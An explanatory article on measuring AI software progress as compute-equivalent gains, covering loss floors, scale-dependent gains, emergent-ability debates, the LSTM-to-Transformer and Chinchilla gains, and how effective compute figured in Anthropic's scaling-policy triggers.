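# Comparing AI software efficiency across paradigms when new methods bring new abilities

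## How progress in AI software is counted as saved compute

Progress in AI software means getting more from a given amount of computation. It comes from new model designs, new training procedures and better training data, and it adds to the progress developers make by running more chips for longer. Researchers usually express it as saved computation. If a new method reaches the same result as an older one with a tenth of the computation, they count a tenfold gain.

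Measuring progress as saved compute is appealing because it puts a new architecture, a cleaner dataset and a larger data centre into one unit. But it assumes that the older method could have achieved the same result with more compute. Some changes in AI software have given models abilities that no earlier model showed, and it is unclear how much compute the older method would have needed to match them, or whether any amount would have been enough. Forecasts of AI progress and arguments about AI systems speeding up their own development rely on these compute multipliers, so they are subject to the same uncertainty.

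### Training compute, loss and the shifted curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss on a test text is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always assigned probability 1/2 to the right token would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always assigned it probability 1 would have a loss of 0.

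Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and over wide ranges a formula of this shape fits the results:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data, and E is the performance floor, the loss that remains however much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a floor of 1.9 in its experiments with small language models. Plotting the loss above the floor against compute, with both axes logarithmic, gives a straight line with slope −α. The slope tends to be shallow. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove only about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor.

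Suppose a new method needs a third of the compute at every level of loss. Its curve is L(C) = E + A × (3C)^(−α), which is the same straight line moved to the left by about half an order of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). At equal compute, the new method's loss above the floor is about 5 per cent lower. That drop is hard to interpret, whereas a threefold saving in compute can be priced in money.

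### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this multiplier the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted a common currency for improvements that researchers had reported on unrelated tests, since nobody can say how ten points on a mathematics exam compare with ten points on a general knowledge quiz. Their calculation has four steps:

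1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Train a model by the new method with the same compute C and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Each run has to use its compute as efficiently as possible, because a badly planned run of the old method would make the new method look better than it is. Most of the uncertainty comes from the third step, because researchers seldom train the larger old-style model just for the comparison. They usually estimate C′ from a fitted curve or from whatever larger model already exists.

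Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead used published results on techniques that developers apply after the main training run. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. This figure is a lower bound, as are many others in the paper.

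A technique's gain can vary widely between tests. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human examples and ratings, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. A gain is therefore defined relative to a reference task, meaning a test and the score both methods must reach on it, and a reference method, the older method from which C′ is taken. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training compute tends to help on nearly all tasks.

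The ratio also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. In one case, a separate checking model rates 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and submits the best. Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 26, but each answer then takes about 200 times as much compute to produce. Whether that counts as a saving depends on how often people use the model.

### From saved compute to effective compute

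Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated older method. With the threefold method above, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP gets the loss that the old method would have reached with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run counts as 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP. If the next run uses ten times the compute and the same method, it counts as 3 × 10^26. Growth in hardware and growth in software multiply, so they add on a logarithmic scale.

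Laboratories think in much the same terms. *Compute Multipliers*, a blog post prompted by interviews in which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei repeatedly used the phrase, explains that a discovery which raises efficiency by 20 per cent is like having 20 per cent more processors. If anything, it is worth slightly more, because a larger cluster loses some of its added speed to communication between chips. A 5 per cent multiplier would save a company with 4,000 processors at $25,000 each about $5 million. According to the post, Amodei counts such multipliers among Anthropic's most valuable secrets. In the post, the term covers only improvements that hold at all model scales, which is a strong condition.

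Some condition of that kind is unavoidable, because effective compute uses the multiplier for more than it was measured for. A compute-equivalent gain compares the compute two methods need to reach a result that both can reach. Effective compute is usually used to predict what a new, larger run will achieve. Distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a large one, shows that a large measured gain can be a poor basis for such a prediction. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3 per cent of its training compute, a gain of about thirty times. But the small model learned from the large one, whose compute the calculation ignores, and distilling the largest existing model would produce a copy that needs less compute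 but has no new abilities. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the compute of a frontier training run by thirty on this evidence.

Multiplying separately measured gains can overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements to language models one at a time and then all together. The product of the separate gains was a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was a factor of 7.9.

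### Two assumptions, and what breaks them

"Three times as efficient" fully describes a new method only if the old and new methods can both reach the target performance and their performance curves are parallel when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

If the old method cannot reach the target, there is no C′ to divide by C, and the gain has no finite value. In practice, it is often unclear whether the old method could reach the target. It might do so with 10^30 FLOP, but nobody has spent that much, so C′ has to be estimated by extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

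If the curves are not parallel, the gain exists but changes along the curve. Let the new method's line be steeper. The horizontal gap between the lines then widens as compute grows, and a gain of 3 measured on small models may be 10 or 50 on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues accordingly replace the single number with a gain function f(C), which they define so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A published multiplier is the value of this function at one point. (C here is the old method's compute, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's. The ratio is the same, but anyone who compares figures from curves that are not parallel has to check which budget the figure refers to.)

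Many improvements satisfy both assumptions fairly well. Filtering the training data better, or changing how a model keeps track of word order, may do little more than move the curve of performance against compute sideways. A paradigm is a family of methods with its own curve. Changing the paradigm alters the curve's slope, its limit or the range of tasks, so at least one assumption fails.

- Recurrent networks, among them the long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) that were standard in language modelling until about 2017, read a text one token at a time and carry forward what came before in a memory of fixed size.
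- Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, let the model draw directly on any earlier token in the passage, and Gundlach and colleagues find that their loss falls more steeply with compute than that of LSTMs.
- Reasoning models are mostly Transformers that developers have trained further, largely by trial and reward, to write out long intermediate working before they answer; they solve some problems that earlier models almost never solved, which leaves the older method's C′ in doubt.

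The Epoch AI essay counts both transitions as software progress, along with smaller changes such as data filtering. They are software progress in the ordinary sense, but measuring them all with the same kind of number is a problem.

### Who relies on effective compute

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI systems come to do the research themselves, an r above 1 implies a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates even though hardware stays fixed. An r below 1 implies that the feedback fades.

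Researchers who model such a "takeoff" usually measure software quality by compute efficiency. Their estimates therefore rest partly on compute-equivalent gains, and errors in measuring those gains carry through to their conclusions. Forecasters depend on the multiplier more directly. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough training compute for transformative AI, and faster software progress brings that date forward by reducing the compute they need. Her original median was around 2050. According to the Epoch AI essay, the essayist Scott Alexander has since argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress.

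Counting software progress matters for safety policies because a developer that tracked only its training compute could release a much stronger model without noticing, if the improvement came from better methods. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to guard against this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a later forum post, reproduces the rule, which required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Doubling the compute and using a method twice as efficient would together have been enough to trigger a test.

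The rule proved hard to apply precisely. The 2023 policy also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models under test and the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that sort, dropped the figure, and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. The fourfold trigger remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), but there it applied to performance on automated tests in risky domains. For fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run, Anthropic counted six calendar months, explaining that it did not yet have a metric for their effect. This is a considerable gap because reasoning models owe much of their ability to this kind of training. The same version set its highest threshold for automated AI research at a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

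Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and effective compute is no longer a trigger. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the term appears only in the record of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, and it does not define "significantly" by a multiple of compute. The threshold for automated research depends on a doubled rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". A footnote still uses the old arithmetic to illustrate this doubling. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring two years of progress, or 81-fold.

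Anthropic's recent use of the threshold suggests that more than the wording has changed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had just finished an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this figure on a capability index that combines many benchmarks,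 so it did not have to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same scores.

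## When the saving has no finite value

The estimate of C′, the compute the old method would need to match the new one, can go wrong in four ways. C′ may exist but give a different gain at every scale. It may grow without limit as the target approaches the old method's performance floor. The old method may not produce the kind of output the task requires, so there is no curve from which to read C′. Or the new method may need less compute on some tasks and more on others, so the separate gains do not give an overall ranking. Only the performance floor produces a strictly infinite gain, and there are two objections even to that.

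### A gain that changes with scale

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, use an analogy from ordinary programming. Suppose one program solves a problem of size N in 1,000 × N steps and another solves it in N² steps. At N = 100, the N² program is ten times faster. At N = 1,000 they tie, and at N = 1,000,000 the N² program is a thousand times slower. The gain from switching can be calculated exactly for any given N, but no single figure holds for all N.

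Neural networks behave like this too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who gave a miniature Vision Transformer (a Transformer adapted to images) the same compute as an image network from 1989. It performed poorly, although large Vision Transformers are among the best models in Erdil and Besiroglu's data. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe a similar reversal for instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). In one set of experiments, it made models worse (a gain below 1) if their training had used 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less, and it helped (a gain above 1) only at about 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from LSTMs to Transformers grows with compute. In all these examples the arithmetic works, as long as the scale is reported with the gain.

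### A floor under the old method

Take two methods that both follow L(C) = E + A × C^(−0.1), with the same A, and let only the floors differ. E is 2.0 for the old method and 1.8 for the new one. Solving for compute gives C = (A/(L − E))^10. Dividing the old method's compute by the new method's cancels A and leaves

gain = ((L − 1.8)/(L − 2.0))^10

The table adds compute figures for A = 100. This is fairly realistic, since Gundlach and colleagues fitted constants of 75 and 86 to their two Transformers, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093.

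| Target loss | Old method's compute (FLOP) | New method's compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^19 | about 6 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^21 | 29 |
| 2.2 | 9.8 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 1,024 |
| 2.02 | 9.8 × 10^36 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| 2.0 | no amount suffices | 9.8 × 10^26 | undefined |
| 1.9 | no amount suffices | 1.0 × 10^30 | undefined |

Each halving of the distance to the floor multiplies the old method's compute by 2^10, or 1,024, so almost all of the increase comes in the last tenth or two of loss above the floor. A researcher who compared the methods at a loss of 3.0 would report a sixfold gain and have little reason to expect a much larger one at lower losses.

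The new method reaches a loss of 2.0 at about 10^27 FLOP, with no kink in its curve. Between 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and that point, its loss falls by 0.2, while its effective compute, measured against the old method, rises from 10^27 FLOP to infinity. An infinite gain is therefore compatible with a modest difference in performance. It means that the old method cannot match the new one's loss with any amount of compute, but it doesn't measure how much the new method has improved.

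Whether the infinity appears depends on where the calculation starts. The gain function f(C) starts from the old method's compute. The old method reaches some loss at every budget, and the new method can match it, so f(C) is always finite. In this example, f(C) equals (1 + 0.002 × C^0.1)^10, which grows in proportion to C when C is very large. The division fails only when the calculation starts from a target or from the new method's compute and solves for C′.

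In an appendix on definitions, Gundlach and colleagues write that if an algorithm's performance levels off, the gain function may have no value at some thresholds. Informally, the old method would need "infinite" compute to reach them. They cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who had pointed out that early image models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best current ones. Erdil and Besiroglu were worried that the choice of target affects measured progress. Better algorithms seem to explain almost all of the improvement when the target is hard and much less when it is easy, so estimates of the pace can differ about tenfold.

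### Where floors come from

Part of every loss floor comes from the text itself, because most sentences can continue in several ways and even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Gundlach and colleagues assume that E consists only of this loss, so it should be the same for every method on a given dataset. Their fits are consistent with this assumption, with E close to 1.9 for the LSTM and both Transformers. With E roughly equal across methods, their comparison counts as a scale-dependent gain and not an infinite one.

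The evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests, though. Their measured gaps between the two architectures are all at losses 2.5 or more above the floor, so they had to extrapolate a long way to estimate the floor itself. Other groups' estimates, made on various collections of text, range from 1.68 to 2.01. Uncertainty of that size would make the result of the worked example unreliable. If the old floor were 1.95 instead of 2.0, the gain at a loss of 2.02 would be about 94,000 instead of 26 billion.

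A method can add a shortfall of its own, for example through its architecture. Consider a language model whose only input is the two previous words. After "speaks fluent", the next word might be French, Dutch, Korean or Polish, and an earlier sentence may have settled which. If the four are equally likely given those two words, the model's average loss on the next word cannot go below ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that takes in the whole passage can get close to 0. More training can improve the two-word model's estimates of the four probabilities, but it cannot lower the loss below ln 4. Wei and colleagues mention a comparable limit related to depth, where a problem that takes many reasoning steps in sequence may need a network whose number of layers grows with the number of steps.

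Data can impose a limit in the same way. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, use a formula in which the amount of training text stays fixed while the model grows. The loss then approaches a limit L∞, and the model size needed to reach a loss of η is

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where N₀ and α are fitted constants. N goes to infinity as η approaches L∞, just as the old method's compute does in the table.

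In Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model of image recognition, accuracy is the product of a compute term and a data term, each between 0 and 1, so even unlimited compute cannot raise accuracy above the data term. Their estimates put this ceiling at about 86 per cent for 2012 methods trained on the 1.28 million images used for AlexNet, a well-known classifier of that year. The ceiling ranges from 77 to 91 per cent within the confidence interval of the main coefficient. A leading network from 2021 that used no extra training data scored about 87 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against applying their fit far outside the data, so the estimated ceiling is a hint that old methods faced a real limit, not a measurement of it.

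The third source is the training objective. A model that learns to predict human writing also learns the mistakes in it. Wei and colleagues recount that on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering designed to trip up GPT-3, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common falsehoods, so more compute made their answers worse. But DeepMind's larger model Gopher, trained on the same objective with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, then scored more than 20 per cent above chance on a multiple-choice version.

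Wei and colleagues report a similar case with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected its one-directional architecture or its next-word training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Despite the apparent floor, C′ was finite, at about eight times GPT-3's compute. Even a long stretch of flat results is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit.

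### No output to score

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, which has 1,000 entries on the standard ImageNet test. If it is given the task of proving that there are infinitely many primes, it returns nothing that anyone could mark, so it has no score on the task. The two-word language model has a high floor, but it assigns some probability to every sentence of the proof, so a researcher can measure how badly it does and whether it is improving. Calling the classifier's C′ infinite would wrongly suggest that it has a curve on this task that levels off too early.

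The strength of this verdict depends on how much the old method can change before it counts as a different method. An engineer could replace the classifier's 1,000 labels with 1,000 pieces of words, train the network on text and get a crude language model. The new method could be compared with that model, but the reference method would then be the crude language model rather than the classifier.

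In practice, it is seldom clear that an older model can't produce the right kind of output, so a researcher has to try prompts with a few worked examples before concluding that it can't. Gundlach and colleagues point out, for example, that instruction tuning makes a model more useful without making its main training run more efficient. Although this looks like an ability that the compute measure can't capture, an untuned model will often respond to such prompts with a usable answer that can be scored.

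### Methods that lead on different tasks

Suppose two developers train models with the same compute, one on program code and the other on newspapers. Each model predicts its own kind of text better. The code model's gain over the newspaper model is 100 on a test of code and 1/50 on a test of news. Both gains are finite and a researcher could measure them exactly, but could not say which method is more efficient without deciding how much code matters relative to news. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the two gains is about 1.4, which slightly favours the code model. With double weight on news, it falls to about 0.34, which favours the newspaper model.

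Gundlach and colleagues had a similar problem with training data. They ran no experiments on it, partly because a loss is relative to a dataset and so provides no neutral way to compare two datasets. Floors also cause problems for averages across tasks. If the old method can never reach the target on one task, the average gain is infinite, however little weight that task carries. If each method has a task that the other can never do, the average is undefined.

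### Could enough compute always close the gap?

One objection to claims of infinite gains is that enough compute solves anything. A computer can check a formal proof, so a program that lists every string of symbols, shortest first, and checks each one will eventually find a proof if there is one. For questions whose answers a computer can't check this way, a big enough lookup table would contain the right replies.

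For problems with a mechanical check, this is correct in principle, and the compute required is easy to estimate. GPT-2's vocabulary, which Gundlach and colleagues also used, has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Going through them all would take roughly 10^445 times the training compute of GPT-4, even at one operation per string, which is far too few to check anything. The lookup table is even less practical, because covering every question of 100 tokens takes 10^470 entries, and somebody has to work out the answers before storing them. The table therefore doesn't explain where the ability comes from.

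A saving of 10^445 is finite, but no decision would change if it were infinite. The saving of 2.6 × 10^10 in the worked example is different. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, compute would grow by a factor of 2.6 × 10^10 in about 17 years, if chips, power and money allowed, but would take more than 700 years to grow by a factor of 10^445. Whether the old method could reach a target therefore depends on the budget and date being considered. If it would still fall short at the largest budget being considered, one can report only a lower bound on the saving. For example, if that budget is 10^30 FLOP and the new method reached the target with 10^26, the saving is more than 10,000, and it makes little practical difference whether the true figure is a billion or infinity.

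A brute-force search program is also a different method, not the old one with more compute. The objection is stronger where the floor comes from a setting that the old method's users could have relaxed. They might let the two-word model's window grow with the compute budget, to three words, then five, then ten. Each window length has its own floor, but the family as a whole has no floor above the unpredictability of the text, so C′ is finite for every target above that level. The compute needed still rises steeply with window length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 2.5 billion possible contexts of two tokens and about 10^47 of ten.

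On those terms, the objection removes the performance floor and leaves a gain that varies with scale, often sharply. It does not help with the image classifier, which needs to be replaced rather than enlarged, or with the code and newspaper models, which are not short of compute. Researchers have tried a milder variant of brute-force search to test what reasoning models add, sampling many answers from an older language model and keeping any that are right.

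### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The other objection is that claims about what an older model couldn't do usually rest on test scores, and a score can stay at zero while the model improves.

Wei and colleagues gathered the best-known examples of emergent abilities, calling an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA did the same at 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models from three families scored no better than chance with around 10^22 FLOP and much better with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

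These jumps are evidence against infinite gains, although people often cite them as proof that AI can acquire wholly new abilities. Someone with only the small models might have concluded that the method could never do arithmetic. The method had a finite C′ all along, but no one could have estimated it from scores that were all zero.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the row of zeros often comes from the scoring method. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.03 per cent to 3, 33 and 77 per cent. On a test of a hundred questions, a model at 0.03 per cent will almost certainly score zero, so a steady improvement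 in accuracy per digit will look sudden.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers turned the sudden rise into a gradual one. With the strict score but many more test questions, even the smallest model was above chance. The paper also examined the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules, one that demands an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in small image networks. An ordinary measure of how well a network reconstructed pictures improved smoothly, but the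 improvement looked abrupt when the score counted only pictures with an error below a cutoff.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still near chance. But they argued that this neither explained the jumps in scores nor predicted where they would occur. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, not that such abilities are impossible. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, on which several of the claims of emergence rest.

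Using a smoother score does not change C′ in the compute-equivalent gain. In the five-digit example, 50 per cent accuracy corresponds to p = 0.87, so the old method reaches both at the same compute. A smoother score does give researchers a visible slope to extrapolate from, and many apparent floors then turn out to be gains that vary with scale.

A new score does not remove a real floor on the loss. Suppose the old method's loss per step of a proof cannot go below 0.20, and the new method's cannot go below 0.02. On a single step the two look close, with success rates of 82 and 98 per cent. On a proof of 50 steps, all of which must be right, the rates are 0.005 and 37 per cent. All-or-nothing scoring is fair here because one false step invalidates a proof. A new score also cannot help with the classifier, which has no output to rescore, or settle how much code matters relative to news.

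### Experiments since 2024

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the scoring argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and later experiments give them some support. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed similarly regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

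They repeated the exam tests with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. Before it, the probability that the models gave to the right answer stayed at the level of guessing. The Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, did improve, but it never fell below 0.75. A model scores 0.75 by giving each of the four options equal probability, so it can improve to that point by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without knowing the right ones. This is good evidence that some flat stretches are real, but it comes from one family of architectures, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

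A loss threshold also explains why flat scores are hard to interpret. A method whose loss floor is below the threshold will acquire the ability at some finite size, given by the formula for N, but a method whose floor is above it never will. Both methods score at chance until the first one reaches the threshold.

Another group of follow-ups attributes sudden jumps in ability to chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition many times, from different random starting points, and then tested on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of runs that did well and one of runs that did badly. The paper shows that the same experiment can produce either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on which starting point is picked. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention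 Patterns* (2026) looks for the mechanism in Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly, and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

The disagreement is also partly about how to define emergence and how to prompt models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it growing continuously. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the view that larger models just get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and that instruction tuning adds to the effect. If that is right, an older model's failure may reflect how researchers prompted it as much as what it could do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still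 presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

The work on random starting points complicates even finite gains, because C′ depends on how reliably training must succeed. Suppose one training run in three succeeds at some budget, and nine in ten succeed at ten times that budget. A researcher whose only run happened to succeed at the lower budget would put C′ there, while a company that needed the ability on its first attempt would put it ten times higher.

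## From LSTMs to Transformers: a gain that grows with compute

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the slope of the loss curve, so its gain is finite at every scale but varies with scale. Researchers began to study the switch closely because they could not account for the estimated progress in training efficiency. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used hundreds of published models to estimate that training methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known improvements on small models, they could account for very little of this gain. Even after adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and one change of architecture, they reached a factor of only about 76. They attribute the shortfall to a few changes that save far more compute in large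 training runs than in small ones.

### Three families of small models

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on C4, a public collection of web text. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and followed a strong recipe from 2017. The two families of Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The modern Transformers used components that have become standard since 2017, while the early-style ones used older versions of four of them: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. The researchers chose learning rates separately for each family by trying eight values at each of eleven model sizes.

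For each family, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law, A × C^(−α), to the results from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

| Model family | A | α | Loss above the floor removed by 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
| Early-style Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

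At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of the modern Transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. (The rounded constants in the table give 6.8 and 24.5. Recovering compute from loss means raising numbers to powers of 11 to 15, which magnifies small rounding errors.)

Both gains come from fitted lines, so they are less direct than they look. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, they got 5.9 for the first gain. The second probably already involves some extrapolation. On the fitted line, the LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the lower loss, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10^17, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

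The two Transformer families have almost the same slope. Tested separately, the newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17, the newer encoding of word order 1.44, normalising before each attention step instead of after it 1.87, and a simpler form of normalisation 1.09. The learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 3.55 between early-style and modern Transformers, but the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part does more harm in a modern model than in an older one. They treat the gain from all these changes as constant, which is a simplification, because even a difference of 0.004 between the exponents would multiply the gain by about 1.8 over six orders of magnitude.

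### The gain function for two slopes

Let the old method's loss be E + A₁ × C^(−α₁) and the new method's E + A₂ × C^(−α₂), with the same floor E. If the old method has compute C, the new method matches it with the compute C_new that satisfies

A₂ × C_new^(−α₂) = A₁ × C^(−α₁)

Solving for C_new and dividing C by it gives the gain function:

f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

The gain is constant when the slopes are equal, because the exponent of C is then zero. When the new method has the steeper slope, the gain grows as a power of compute and falls below 1 at small enough budgets. The lines for the LSTM and the early-style Transformer cross at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, far below the range of the fit. If the lines held that far down, the LSTM would be the better choice at budgets below the crossing.

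The same derivation can start from the new method's compute. If the new method has C, the gain is

g(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

f and g are equal when the lines are parallel, but here they differ by an amount that grows with compute. The gains below use the rounded constants for the LSTM and the early-style Transformer.

| Compute C (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has C | Gain if the Transformer has C |
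|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 13 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 40 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 230 | 1,400 |
| 10^25 | 1,200 | 12,000 |

The third row uses the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest runs used far more, about 1,500 times as much for GPT-4. A Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP has the same loss as an LSTM trained with 1.8 × 10^25, a gain of about 1,400. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP has the same loss as a Transformer trained with 5.6 × 10^19, a gain of about 230. Both gains are correct readings of the same two lines, but they differ by a factor of six because they are taken at different losses.

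The published gain for this step is 1,309, which fits the reading where the budget is the Transformer's compute, although Gundlach and colleagues define C in their gain function as the older method's compute. For effective compute, the new method's compute is the useful starting point, since a developer knows how much compute the new model used and wants to know how much the old method would have needed. Other papers start from the old method's compute. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) explains a 40 per cent saving at 10^20 FLOP as a new model needing 6 × 10^19 FLOP to match an old-style model trained with 10^20, a gain of 1.67.

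### Splitting a budget between parameters and text

The other large scale-dependent change is a rule for allocating training compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model only by using less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally, a rule now named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced the error in the first rule to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

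Since the architecture stays the same, Gundlach and colleagues could calculate this gain without training anything. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct,

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and compared the losses that result from each rule's choice of N and D. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens, and reaches the same loss as the Kaplan model with 3.7 times less compute.

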